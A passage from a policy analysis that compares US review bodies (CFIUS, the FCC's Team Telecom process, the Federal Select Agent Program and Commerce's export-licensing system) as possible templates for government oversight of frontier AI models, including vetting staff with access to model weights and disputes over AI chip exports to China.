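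Rasser accepts this and would give developers more protection than foreign buyers get. The government would have to prove its case, its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline, and courts could review the result. He is probably right, because an American developer that can't release its model may lose its main business, while a foreign buyer who loses an American deal can invest elsewhere.

Delay would also do more harm. CFIUS reviews that ended without an investigation took 45 days on average in 2025, so the committee used nearly all its allotted time even in easier cases. Half of the cases that went to investigation took 91 days or more. Rasser replies that his 30-day review would mostly overlap with tests that developers already run, and that companies can plan for a scheduled review but not for a sudden shutdown. The overlap would save time only if the government tested something close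 to the final model.

It is also unclear which department should chair the committee, as the Treasury chairs CFIUS. Romney's bill named the Commerce Department, which would certainly notice the harm from blocking a good model but also promotes American AI abroad. A chair with such an interest is acceptable in CFIUS because the other members can force an investigation and the lead agency must sign the clearance. An AI committee under the Commerce Department would need the same two safeguards.

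## A licensing commission that takes security advice

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a civilian agency, decides which companies may carry calls and data between the United States and other countries. If an applicant has a large enough foreign owner, the FCC first asks for advice from Team Telecom, a group of officials from the security departments.

The main attraction of this design is that the government doesn't have to build a new regulator. The FCC already takes applications in public, accepts comments and gives written reasons that a company can challenge in court. Security officials join that procedure to answer one question, whether the licence would endanger national security or law enforcement. The FCC handles prices and competition and leaves tracking foreign spies to them. Because the company can't start the service without a licence, it also has a strong reason to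 answer questions from both and accept their conditions.

### From informal habit to executive order

The arrangement began in 1995, when the FCC said it would consult other agencies about applicants with foreign ties. Two years later it added that the agencies must agree on their advice before submitting it in writing for the public file. The FCC also promised to defer to their expertise on security. This history comes from NTIA's *Reply of the National Telecommunications and Information Administration* (2018), a filing by the Commerce Department office that passes the government's advice to the FCC.

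The Departments of Justice, Homeland Security and Defense did the security reviews. They had no deadline, and the FCC's practice was to wait until they finished. Their legal role was only to advise, but they could block an application by not completing the review, without any official having to formally reject it.

President Trump formalised the group in April 2020 through the White House's *Executive Order 13913* (2020). The Attorney General chairs it, and the Secretaries of Defense and Homeland Security are the other members, though the president can add more. If the members can't reach consensus, they vote, and the Attorney General breaks any tie.

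Eleven other officials are advisers, including the Secretaries of State, the Treasury and Commerce. If the members want the FCC to refuse a licence, revoke one or impose unusual conditions, the advisers have 21 days to object. After an objection, more senior officials must discuss the case, but if they still disagree, only the members vote. The Director of National Intelligence, also an adviser, writes a threat assessment for every case within 30 days.

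Every permanent voting member of Team Telecom is responsible for security or law enforcement, whereas in CFIUS the Treasury chairs and the Commerce Department has a vote. Team Telecom's membership is reasonable as long as the FCC weighs its advice against the benefits of a new competitor or cable. If the FCC always defers, nobody with a vote will argue for those benefits.

### How an application moves

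The FCC (2020) adopted matching rules that autumn. It normally refers applications for international service or for undersea cables landing in the United States if a foreign investor holds at least 10 percent of the applicant. It also refers broadcasters' and wireless companies' requests to exceed the legal limits on foreign ownership.

The network company Level 3 objected that ownership was a poor sign of danger but suggested no better one. The 10 percent rule is crude, but any company can work out in advance whether it applies.

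The FCC doesn't refer some low-risk cases to the agencies, such as an application from an international carrier that they cleared without conditions in the past 18 months and that has no new foreign owner. It refused to exempt deals that CFIUS had already reviewed, because its referrals also cover law enforcement, foreign policy and trade. CFIUS also doesn't disclose its cases, so the FCC learns of a review only if the applicant mentions it.

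The rules require a company to answer a standard set of questions about its owners and network when it applies. The FCC then refers the application to Team Telecom by public notice, and Team Telecom can ask the FCC to delay its decision.

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Team Telecom sends any further questions | 30 days from referral, unless the FCC allows longer |
| The company answers, and the Attorney General decides that the answers are complete | None |
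| Initial review | 120 days |
| Secondary assessment, if standard conditions would not deal with the risk | 90 more days |
| Advisers consider a refusal or unusual conditions | 21 days |
| The Commerce Department's office passes the advice to the FCC | 7 days |

The FCC expected most reviews to take 127 days and the most complex to take 238, with a few more weeks if a disagreement reached the president. But Kent Bressie, a telecommunications lawyer, wrote in an advisory on the executive order that its time limits had "significant loopholes" (Bressie, 2020).

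The second row of the table has an obvious gap. The 120 days begin only when the Attorney General accepts the company's answers as complete, so a further round of questions postpones the start. The FCC closed part of this gap by allowing itself to start the 120 days if Team Telecom takes too long to send its questions, but it set no limit on how long the Attorney General can take to accept the answers.

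Team Telecom can then tell the FCC that it has no objection, recommend a refusal, or recommend a licence with conditions. The company accepts the conditions in a letter of assurances, which it alone signs, or in a national security agreement, which the agencies sign too. The FCC usually makes compliance a condition of the licence, so a company that breaks its promises can lose it.

If the deadline passes with no advice, the FCC may decide without it. Under the old practice, an application stopped if the security departments didn't respond. The FCC doesn't have to use this power, and it may rarely want to, because commissioners who licensed a carrier without hearing from the departments would take the blame if the carrier turned out to be spying.

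### Who has the last word

The FCC does. Its rules say that it gives the agencies appropriate deference but makes "its own independent decision".

The FCC has had few hard cases in which to show that independence. Before 2018 the executive branch had never recommended refusing this type of licence on national-security and law-enforcement grounds, according to the FCC (2019). The agencies either had no comment or asked for conditions, which the FCC typically imposed. When they did recommend a refusal, the FCC agreed. It followed their advice again in 2022 when it revoked the licences of China Unicom, a Chinese state-owned carrier, according to the law firm Taft's *Team Telecom's Laser-Sharp Focus on China*.

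The FCC's agreement in these cases doesn't prove that it merely obeys, because the advice may have been right. But a regulator that gathers little intelligence of its own will find it hard to dispute the advice. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably also dismiss commissioners who reject his security departments' advice.

The FCC has been more independent about procedure. The executive branch asked it to refer applications for satellite ground stations, and the FCC declined unless the applicant also needed a ruling on foreign ownership. It also decided to stop routinely referring international carriers that already had a security agreement and no new foreign owners. The agencies had opposed this change in 2016 but no longer did by 2020. So the FCC has real control over which cases the agencies see, though it rarely disputes their conclusions.

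### Eight years for China Mobile

China Mobile USA, a Delaware company ultimately owned by the Chinese government, applied in September 2011 for permission to carry traffic between the United States and other countries. On September 30 the FCC took the application off its fast track at the agencies' request. The agencies sent their first questions five days later and several more rounds into 2012.

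Two years after that, the company still had no answer. In October 2014 its lawyer, Bressie, met FCC officials to complain about the delay and the lack of a timetable. China Mobile International (USA)'s *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation* (2014) records its argument that the wait put it at a disadvantage against competitors, including other Chinese carriers that already had licences. It had bought equipment whose cost it couldn't recover. The company also thought the delay broke American commitments at the World Trade Organization.

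In May 2015 the government sent China Mobile a letter explaining what it considered in such reviews. The company replied in June with a detailed proposal for reducing the risk. The next step NTIA lists is a meeting 17 months later, in November 2016, where officials asked whether the company would accept a narrower licence. The company answered in early December. The government recommended a refusal 19 months later, on July 2, 2018.

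NTIA said then that "significant engagement" with the company had failed to resolve the concerns. In NTIA's later filing, the government argued that state ownership alone didn't make a company dangerous, but that China had a history of spying on the United States and China Mobile had the size, money and technical skill to help. A licence would give the company more access to American telephone lines, fibre-optic cables and satellites.

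China Mobile replied that it was an American company subject to American law. The government answered that any hostile state could set up a subsidiary in Delaware, so accepting the argument would make security reviews pointless. It also doubted that American courts could reach the parent companies. Pangang, another Chinese state-owned firm, had spent more than six years contesting criminal summonses, including some that prosecutors delivered to a subsidiary's office in New Jersey.

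China Mobile had to show that a licence would serve the public interest and that the FCC should not defer to the agencies in this case. The government put much of its evidence in an unclassified filing, which the company could answer, and the rest in a classified appendix, which the company could not read and so could not rebut. This is still fairer than refusing a licence without giving reasons.

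All five FCC commissioners voted on May 9, 2019, to refuse the licence. The commission found that no agreement with the company could deal with the risks. The agencies' recommendation was a significant factor, according to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Blocks China Mobile USA from Entering the US Telecom Market* (2019). A federal appeals court later described the decision in similar terms (Collins, in *China Unicom (Americas) Ops. v. FCC*).

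The security review took almost seven of the nearly eight years. The case was hard because the agencies had never before recommended such a refusal, and some of the time went on questions that only China Mobile could answer. But no rule required officials to stop negotiating once they doubted that any conditions would work, and the FCC waited for them. If the 2020 time limits had applied, counting from the company's June 2015 proposal, the FCC could have expected advice by February 2016. The Attorney General could still have delayed it by calling the company's answers incomplete.

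The delay did little harm to security, because China Mobile couldn't sell the licensed services while it waited. Delay is much more dangerous when a company already has its licence.

### Watching companies that have a licence

Before the reform, follow-up was so poor that the government lost touch with some of the companies it was supposed to monitor. Between 2015 and 2020 the FCC terminated 14 international licences because the carriers, all of which had security agreements, answered neither the agencies nor the FCC. In many cases the telephone numbers were wrong and the letters came back. The FCC could at least impose this penalty without reaching the company. Licence holders must now report a change of contact details within 30 days.

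Executive Order 13913 makes Team Telecom responsible for monitoring the conditions it recommends, and lets its members vote to reopen a licence that they or their predecessors reviewed. It also requires them to choose monitoring methods that do not "unduly constrain Committee resources". The Justice Department has to provide the money and administrative support, but the order provides no new funds. A committee short of inspectors could comply by reading companies' own reports.

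The government has used its power over existing licences in important cases. The FCC (2021) revoked licences that China Telecom's American subsidiary had applied for in 2001 and 2002, partly because the company had broken promises it made to the security agencies in 2007. The FCC based its decision on unclassified evidence and treated the classified evidence as additional support, which made the decision easier to defend when carriers went to court. Still, a foreign government had owned a licensed carrier for about two decades before the FCC acted.

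The FCC decided in 2020 that companies should answer the standard questions when they file new applications, so that reviews could start sooner. The change took effect only in September 2024, according to the National Law Review's *ALERT* (2024). The figures of 127 and 238 days were forecasts, made before the FCC had any experience with the new system.

### What could take the place of a licence for AI

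The design works only where the law requires a licence, and even in telecommunications that leaves gaps. China Mobile International (USA)'s *Notice of Ex Parte Presentation* (2016) describes the planned services its representatives discussed with FCC staff that November. Several needed no international licence, including cloud computing and data storage. The company was already selling some services that needed no licence while its application was pending. The FCC's refusal in 2019 therefore barred China Mobile from the services that required a licence but left it free to sell others, which might also involve sensitive data.

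The United States has no federal licence for frontier AI models, and the testing scheme in Executive Order 14409 can't be used to create one. A phone company has to wait if a security agency is slow to review it, but an AI developer can release its model before the review is finished. Any substitute for a licence must let officials withhold something the developer wants until the review is complete.

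Government contracts are the easiest substitute, because an agency can set conditions on what it buys without a new law. It could refuse to buy a model until the civilian testing centre had examined it and the NSA had given advice. This would work well for models the government uses, but it would do little about models sold only to private customers or given away. A developer that disliked the conditions could also give up the contract and release the model anyway. The security agency giving the advice might also be the buyer, which would create a conflict of interest.

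Controlling access to computing power would extend the commission's reach. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. Congress could require data centres to check that a developer has registered for review before they run a very large training job. The check would come before the model existed, when a delay would harm security least but frustrate the developer most.

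But it would come too early for officials to judge what the model can do, so they would need a second review before release. Some developers also own their data centres, and a rule that relied on data-centre owners to check the developers renting from them would need separate inspections for these companies. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that the cost of building a given model keeps falling, so a limit based on computing power would gradually miss models as dangerous as those it once covered.

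A third possibility is to regulate AI through the licences that some of its customers already hold. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, could require reactor owners to use only reviewed models in safety systems, and could take security advice on which models qualify. That would protect a reactor from a faulty or sabotaged model, but not from a hacker who uses another model to attack it, which is the danger that most concerns the NSA.

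Computing power is the best of these substitutes, but to make it work Congress would have to pass a law almost as ambitious as one creating a licence. A licence would be easier to understand, and legislators could copy the better parts of the FCC's procedure. A civilian regulator would publish its test for which models to refer to the security agencies, as the FCC does with its 10 percent rule. The agencies would have a fixed time to answer, starting on a date they don't control. Once that time ran out, the regulator would have to make its decision.

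## Science agencies that license laboratories while the FBI vets people

Under the Federal Select Agent Program, an American laboratory needs a science agency's permission to keep the most dangerous germs and toxins, and the FBI checks the people who will handle them. The program lists these germs and toxins as "select agents."

### The case for dividing the work

A microbiologist can tell whether a laboratory's filters will contain anthrax, and an FBI analyst can find out whether a technician is a fugitive. Neither needs the other's expertise or agreement to finish their own part. In CFIUS, by contrast, a disagreement between departments about one deal can go to the president.

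Dividing the work also makes secrets easier to handle. The FBI can search classified files about the technician and tell the science agency only whether she falls into a category that the law lists, so the scientists never need to read the files.

The FBI's role is also narrow. Under the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, the Attorney General, whose department includes the FBI, searches government databases for the "sole purpose" of finding out whether a person is in one of those categories. The FBI has no say in whether the research is worthwhile or the building is safe.

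This division of work depends on laboratory safety and staff trustworthiness being separate questions. For dangerous germs they mostly are, because a broken filter is dangerous even if the staff are trustworthy, and so is a terrorist in a well-built laboratory.

### The 2002 law and its two departments

Congress first regulated transfers of dangerous germs in 1996, after someone in the United States illegally obtained plague bacteria by mail order. That law covered only transfers. Anthrax letters mailed in September and October 2001 killed five people, and in 2002 Congress extended the controls to possession and use.

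The 2002 law split the work between two departments. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), in the Health Department, regulates agents that threaten people, such as Ebola. The Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), in the Agriculture Department, regulates those that threaten animals or plants, such as the foot-and-mouth virus. Both agencies regulate anthrax, which threatens people and livestock, but a laboratory can apply to either.

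| Question | Who answers it |
|---|---|
| Which germs and toxins need control? | The Health and Agriculture Departments |
| Are the laboratory's building and procedures good enough? | CDC or APHIS |
| Does this person fall into a category in the law? | The FBI |
| Should someone who is only under suspicion have access? | The Health or Agriculture Department, after consulting the Attorney General |
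| Is this person suited to work with the most dangerous agents? | The laboratory |

### One laboratory and one new employee

Suppose a public university in Ohio wants to study anthrax bacteria and has hired Maya Lindqvist, a Swedish microbiologist with a valid work visa.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), the university first names a responsible official, who must be present at the site and make sure that it follows the rules. The FBI checks this person. For a private company, the FBI would also check the company and anyone who owned half of it or managed the work.

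The university then sends CDC its application, and CDC can ask for the university's security, safety and emergency plans. Inspectors visit before CDC decides. Inspecting a simple laboratory can take one or two people one day, while a large one can take up to ten people a couple of weeks, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). If CDC approves the application, the university gets a certificate for particular agents and activities at one location. The certificate lasts at most three years, and inspectors can return without warning.

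Before Lindqvist can handle the bacteria, the university must decide that she has a legitimate need to, and she must send the FBI a form and her fingerprints. According to the FBI's *Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group (BRAG) Security Risk Assessment (SRA) Overview* (2024), analysts then search criminal, immigration and military records, Canadian police data and classified FBI files. They send the result to CDC, which grants or denies access.

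The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* lists nine kinds of "restricted person", whom CDC must refuse. Four concern crime: people under indictment for an offence that carries more than a year in prison, people convicted of one, fugitives, and users of illegal drugs. Two concern nationality and immigration: people in the country unlawfully, and citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents. Anyone who acts for such a government is also barred. The other three cover members or agents of terrorist organisations, people dishonourably discharged from the US armed forces, and people committed to a mental institution or formally judged mentally unfit.

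Some of these categories are blunt. The FBI tells applicants that marijuana use within the past year disqualifies them, even in a state where it is legal.

If a federal law-enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects Lindqvist of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent group or of being a foreign agent, CDC can decide whether to refuse her, limit her access or approve her. This discretion is fairer than an automatic ban because the suspicion may be wrong. But CDC has no investigators of its own to test the suspicion, so it will probably be reluctant to approve her.

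Anthrax is also a Tier 1 agent, one of those that could do the most damage if misused. President Obama ordered this stricter tier in 2010. For Tier 1 agents, the university must assess Lindqvist's suitability before she starts and keep assessing it afterwards. It must also give staff ways to report worrying behaviour, including their own. The regulation doesn't define suitability, so two universities could reach different conclusions about her. If she wanted to work unescorted with smallpox, she would also need a Top Secret clearance.

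Lindqvist's access lasts up to three years, and the FBI keeps monitoring her during that time. The FBI can receive an alert if the police arrest her, and because she was born abroad, it also receives one if her fingerprints turn up in a later Homeland Security search. If CDC refuses her access, she has 180 days to appeal to the Health Department, and can then go to court.

### What the figures show

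The Federal Select Agent Program published its annual report for 2024 in September 2025.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered laboratories and other organisations | 230 |
| People with an active FBI assessment | 8,902 |
| People denied access | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Reported thefts | 0 |
| Reported losses | 9 |
| Reported releases | 273 |

Of the nine losses, eight were mistakes in the records, and in the other case the laboratory found the missing material. None of the releases made anyone ill or spread outside a laboratory. Laboratories have to report a release even when the agent escapes only from its safety cabinet into the room.

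By July 2024 the FBI had completed 88,536 assessments and found 500 restricted people, or about one for every 180 assessments. It is hard to tell from these figures how much the checks achieve. Most people who know they would fail probably never apply, so the checks may keep out more people than the FBI counts. The checks could also miss dangerous people with clean records.

### An insider and a bad procedure

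The anthrax letters are a troubling case for this design, although they led Congress to adopt it. The FBI's suspect was a government scientist with authorised access to anthrax. He died before trial, so no jury tested the evidence. The FBI's current checks, introduced after the attacks, might well have cleared him, since they screen mainly for criminal records, immigration problems and known links to terrorists. The suitability rules for Tier 1 agents are better designed to catch a trusted insider, because colleagues may notice changes that no database records, but the rules depend on colleagues being willing to report a friend.

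In May 2015 the Defense Department discovered that an Army laboratory had been shipping live anthrax by mistake for 12 years. It had sent the bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories around the world, but nobody became infected.

The laboratory had tried to kill the bacteria while keeping them useful for research, a process known as inactivation. The procedure failed, so a better background check would not have helped. The failure could also have given unvetted staff at other laboratories access to live bacteria, since laboratories that receive dead bacteria don't have to register or send their staff's names to the FBI.

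Regulators had paid too little attention to the danger of pathogens surviving inactivation. In *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016), GAO found that nobody knew how many inactivation failures had occurred between 2003 and 2015. Since January 2017, laboratories have had to prove that their inactivation method works, test for surviving pathogens and send a signed certificate with the material.

Experts GAO consulted thought the programme had put security ahead of safety because it began as a response to terrorism. Inspectors spent hours counting vials, although a thief could take a little from one and grow more without changing the count. They also checked that nicknames in the records, such as "Rob", matched registered names such as "Robert". Yet laboratories had reported no thefts since 2003, and the recent scandals all involved accidents.

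APHIS officials replied that Congress had created the programme for security. They added that an inspector can easily see whether a door has a lock, but not whether staff work safely when no inspector is there. That difficulty is real, but it is a poor reason to concentrate on physical security.

### Departments that inspect their own laboratories

GAO's main criticism in 2017 was that the programme wasn't independent. CDC and APHIS regulate laboratories that handle select agents, but they also run some of those laboratories themselves. An inspector who found a serious fault might therefore embarrass their own agency.

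The two agencies had tried to solve this by swapping inspections. From 2012 APHIS was supposed to lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and from March 2015 CDC was supposed to lead inspections of all the Agriculture Department's laboratories. But APHIS still led at least three inspections of its own department's laboratories later that year. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the change.

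Keeping the regulators inside their agencies had some advantages. Inspectors could ask their agencies' scientists about unfamiliar equipment, and CDC officials said that being in an emergency-response office helped them act quickly on the anthrax shipments. Most of the agencies' laboratories also reported to different managers than the inspectors did. Britain, however, gives this work to an independent health and safety agency, and Congress created an outside safety board for the American nuclear weapons sites.

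GAO has closed all 11 of the report's recommendations as implemented. In December 2017 CDC and APHIS adopted a joint procedure for the swap, and they now check who will lead each inspection before it takes place. After the report, the programme also began to schedule inspections by each laboratory's risk and past violations. An outside review in 2019 made eight further recommendations on independence.

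These changes reduce the conflict of interest but do not remove it. The new procedure is narrower than the rule APHIS had overlooked, because it gives CDC the lead only at laboratories that APHIS owns. APHIS can apparently still lead inspections elsewhere in the Agriculture Department. Two agencies that inspect each other also have a reason to be lenient, since each will soon be inspected by the other.

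Congress added an outside check in 2022. If a federal laboratory reports a release, loss or theft, the Health Secretary now has 72 hours to tell two congressional committees.

The most recent changes are more modest. In December 2024 the Health Department removed from its list three species of Brucella, bacteria that infect livestock, which had been among the agents laboratories registered most often. Inspection reports also arrive sooner. In 2016 CDC sent about 27 percent of its reports late, and one took 224 business days. In 2025 the whole programme issued 88 percent of its 164 final reports within its target of 30 business days, according to a June summary by the Federal Select Agent Program (2026). As of August 2026, the rules on who may have access had not changed since January 2017.

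### Vetting AI staff and trusted partners

The most direct use of this design for AI would be to protect a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A civilian agency would register the sites where developers store frontier model weights and inspect security there. Developers would send the FBI the names of staff who could reach the weights. The pathogen rules have a useful definition of access, which covers anyone able to gain possession of an agent. Under the same definition, a system administrator who never opens the files would also need a check.

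Neither agency would have to learn the other's work, because the FBI wouldn't need to understand machine learning and the civilian agency wouldn't need to read intelligence files. The FBI's checks would also suit AI companies better than security clearances, which are very hard for their foreign staff to get. The FBI already keeps track of nearly 9,000 people for the pathogen programme, so the extra work would probably be manageable.

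Congress would need to change the categories, which were written with terrorists in mind. A frontier developer has more reason to fear a foreign government that wants to copy its technology. China is not on the State Department's terrorism list, so a Chinese citizen working in the United States would pass unless an agency already suspected them. Barring all Chinese citizens would exclude many honest researchers and still miss an American whom a foreign intelligence service had bribed. The marijuana rule would exclude capable engineers for little gain in security.

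Even good vetting would not stop outside hackers from stealing a model's weights, so the civilian agency's inspections of computer security would matter at least as much. If the NSA or the Energy Department stored a developer's unreleased model, another agency should inspect that storage, for the same reason that APHIS should not inspect its own laboratories.

The design could also help choose the trusted partners that get early access to models under Executive Order 14409. A civilian agency would check whether a hospital or power company could keep the model secure, and the FBI would check the few employees who would use it. Like a pathogen certificate, the approval could cover only one model and one task, such as repairing the partner's own software.

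Published categories and a right of appeal would make it harder for officials to reward political friends with early access. The main difficulty would be timing. The 2002 law requires the FBI to work "promptly" but sets no deadline, and a partner still waiting for approval when the model came out would lose the benefit of early access. The FBI could avoid this by vetting likely partners' staff in advance. The pathogen programme already lets an approved scientist use that approval when visiting another registered laboratory.

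None of these checks would show whether a model is safe. Honest and careful engineers can build a model that helps a stranger make a nerve agent, just as authorised staff shipped live anthrax. After a public release, most of the model's users will be unvetted. The government would still have to test the model, which is harder to divide between agencies because civilian testers need the NSA's help to interpret their results.

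## A commerce ministry that runs export control with security departments

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of American goods and technology that have both civilian and military uses, including AI chips. The Defense, State and Energy Departments review the applications. Any of them can appeal a decision it disagrees with, as far as the president if necessary.

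### Why put a trade department in charge

An export rule has to define exactly which products need a licence. If officials set the limit for a chip too low, they stop sales of ordinary chips that a foreign rival will supply instead, without improving American security. If they write a vague rule, honest companies can't follow it and others will find a way round it. Supporters of this design expect a trade department to make fewer of these mistakes, because it knows what the industry makes, who else makes it and how the goods reach their buyers.

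The security departments can see the applications and object, so they don't have to trust Commerce's judgment. President Clinton (1995), who set up the present procedure, told Congress it would make licensing more efficient and transparent for exporters while fully protecting national security.

Critics think Commerce will favor sales. A company that loses an order complains to the secretary at once, while the harm from a bad sale may take years to appear. The department also promotes American exports, so it has a conflict of interest like the one that discredited the Atomic Energy Commission. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, accuses the department of resisting other departments' efforts to keep AI chips from companies with ties to China. Cantwell opposes the administration, but President Trump's Treasury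 Secretary has made a similar complaint about one of those companies, Megaspeed.

### From application to president

Under Clinton's *Executive Order 12981* (1995), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has nine days after registering an application to ask for missing information, decide the case itself or refer it to other departments. BIS's current regulation, *Part 750*, encourages it to decide without a referral where it can, but Defense, State and Energy may review any application. Defense looks mainly at military and encryption risks, Energy looks mainly at nuclear risks, and State covers most subjects.

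Each department then has 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. To recommend refusal, it must give reasons and cite the law and regulation that support them. If it misses the deadline or recommends refusal without these, BIS can assume it has no objection. A department therefore can't stop a sale by ignoring the application, as security agencies could at the Federal Communications Commission before 2020.

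If the departments disagree, the case goes to more senior officials until someone can settle it, a process called escalation.

| Step | Who decides | How | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | BIS | Alone | 9 days |
| Referral | Nobody yet; Defense, State and Energy make recommendations | Separately | 30 days |
| Operating Committee | Its chair, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints | Alone, after considering the recommendations | 14 days |
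| Advisory Committee on Export Policy | Assistant secretaries of the four departments | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| Export Administration Review Board | The four secretaries | Majority vote | 5 days to appeal, 11 to decide |
| President | The president | Alone | 5 days to appeal, none to decide |

The time limits add up to 90 days, which is also the order's overall limit for settling a case or sending it to the president. But a hard case can take much longer, because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions and while officials check a foreign buyer or seek assurances from its government.

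The chair of the Operating Committee can approve a licence even if Defense, State and Energy all recommend refusing it. The three departments then have five days to appeal, and a Senate-confirmed official must make the appeal in writing. The head of the department must sign any appeal to the next level. A secretary might do that for a supercomputer but probably not for a shipment of sensors, so Commerce has the advantage in small cases.

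Commerce can lose major disputes because it has one of the four votes on each of the two senior bodies, so the other three departments can overrule it. The order originally gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which closed in 1999. The four remaining members can split evenly, and the order has no rule for breaking a tie. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the CIA take part without a vote.

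Congress has slightly reduced the chair's power. A provision of the U.S. Code published by govinfo allows the Operating Committee to decide some disputes by majority vote, including those about "emerging or foundational technology". A bill described in LegiList's *Export Dispute Resolution Act* would require a majority vote on certain matters, such as exports to countries under comprehensive U.S. arms embargoes. The chair would decide only if there was no majority.

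Exporters have some protection too. They can put their case to the Operating Committee in person. If BIS plans to refuse a licence, it must explain why in writing, as far as security allows, and give the company 20 days to respond. If BIS still refuses, courts can do little to help the company.

Exporters also cannot enforce the time limits, because the executive order gives companies no right to sue over a missed deadline. BIS itself presents the 14-day limit for the first appeal as an average in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Operating Committee (OC)*. In the 2023 fiscal year, BIS handled about 38,000 applications, took 38 days on average and refused about 2 percent, according to figures Reuters reported in August 2025. By the summer of 2025 the system had largely stalled, and Tom's Hardware relayed reports of the worst backlog in 30 years. Thousands of applications were stuck,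 and BIS had lost staff through buyouts and resignations, according to The Standard's *Uncertainty around Nvidia chip exports to Beijing*.

### Adding a company to the list and removing one

BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign companies and other bodies that need a licence to receive some or all of the American goods BIS controls. A committee of the same four departments, chaired by Commerce and joined by the Treasury "where appropriate", decides who goes on the list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* requires a majority vote to add a company and a unanimous vote to remove one or change its entry.

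Suppose the Defense Department suspects that a Malaysian chip buyer is a front for smugglers, but the other three departments disagree. Defense can't put the company on the list. But if the company is already listed, Defense alone can keep it there, even if the others believe it has reformed.

The committee uses the opposite rule for trusted foreign buyers, known as validated end-users, who can receive certain goods without a separate licence each time. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, every member must agree to admit a buyer, but a majority can remove one. Both rules make it easier to restrict a company than to trust it. They protect against lobbying that wins over most of the departments. They also make mistakes hard to correct, which may discourage a careful official from voting to list a company on thin evidence.

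The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, suggests that the voting rule isn't always what matters. Because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean business, suppliers could ship chips to it without a licence. Investigators are now trying to establish whether it was a front for Chinese buyers. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire notes that Nvidia, which designed the chips, reportedly put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list in June 2025. The government took another 17 months to act.

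Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Commerce for the delay in blacklisting Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner. He said the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative had for months favored listing the company (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed*). "Commerce has the pen," he said (Lotz, 2026, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*).

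Rogelberg (2026), in *Scott Bessent says Treasury wanted to blacklist Megaspeed 'for months'*, took this to mean that only Commerce had the power to act, but the regulation gives the decision to the committee. The Bureau of Industry and Security confirms that any member can recommend a change to the list. The Trade Representative is not a regular member. If the Treasury had a vote in this case, the Treasury, Defense and State held three of the five votes, a majority. If it didn't, Defense and State held two of four and needed the vote of the Energy Department, which Bessent did not mention.

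Commerce may have had enough support to block the listing, or it may have prevented a vote. If it prevented a vote, its control of the agenda mattered more than the majority rule. Cantwell's letter also cites reports that Commerce suspended its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted the department.

On November 23, 2026, ten days after news of Bessent's complaint, Commerce added Megaspeed to the list, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the notice also covers six other companies and attributes the decision to the committee. BIS will now normally refuse licences for all seven. The notice cites a significant risk that they would divert chips but does not claim that they had. If that risk was enough in November,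 it was probably enough some months earlier, so the public row seems to have prompted a listing that the committee had not made on its own.

### Who decided on AI chips

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and China and other rivals remained largely cut off. The rule also required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, so a trade department would have controlled exports of models as well as chips. In May, two days before companies had to start complying, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. The department argued that the rule burdened companies and treated friendly countries as second-class.

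Those who objected to either decision could not use the appeals in Executive Order 12981, because they cover only licence applications. A department can take a dispute over one shipment to the president, but the order gives it no such right when Commerce writes or withdraws a rule that governs thousands of shipments.

Decisions about particular chips changed quickly. In April 2025 the administration stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit within the American limits. Three months later it reversed the decision, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia was still filing its licence applications then, but it said the government had assured it "that licenses will be granted", according to S&P Global. If so, someone promised the licences before the other departments had finished, or perhaps even started, their reviews. Commerce began issuing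 the licences around August 8, Reuters and the Financial Times reported, and Nvidia confirmed later that month that some Chinese customers had received them.

Trump himself made the most important decision, announcing on December 8, 2025, that approved customers in China could buy the H200, a much more powerful chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security changed its rules to match five weeks later. According to its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the bureau would now consider applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Chinese buyers had to screen their own customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026).

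The January rule required State, Defense and Energy to examine the applications, and this formal review did take place. The Standard's *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review* cited a Financial Times report that Commerce had finished its analysis while State was holding out for tougher restrictions. Tom's Hardware reported that nearly three months after Trump's announcement, a Commerce official told a House hearing that, as far as he knew, the department had not approved any H200 sales. TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) reported that by mid-May about ten Chinese companies had approval but no chips, partly because the Chinese government had its own security concerns.

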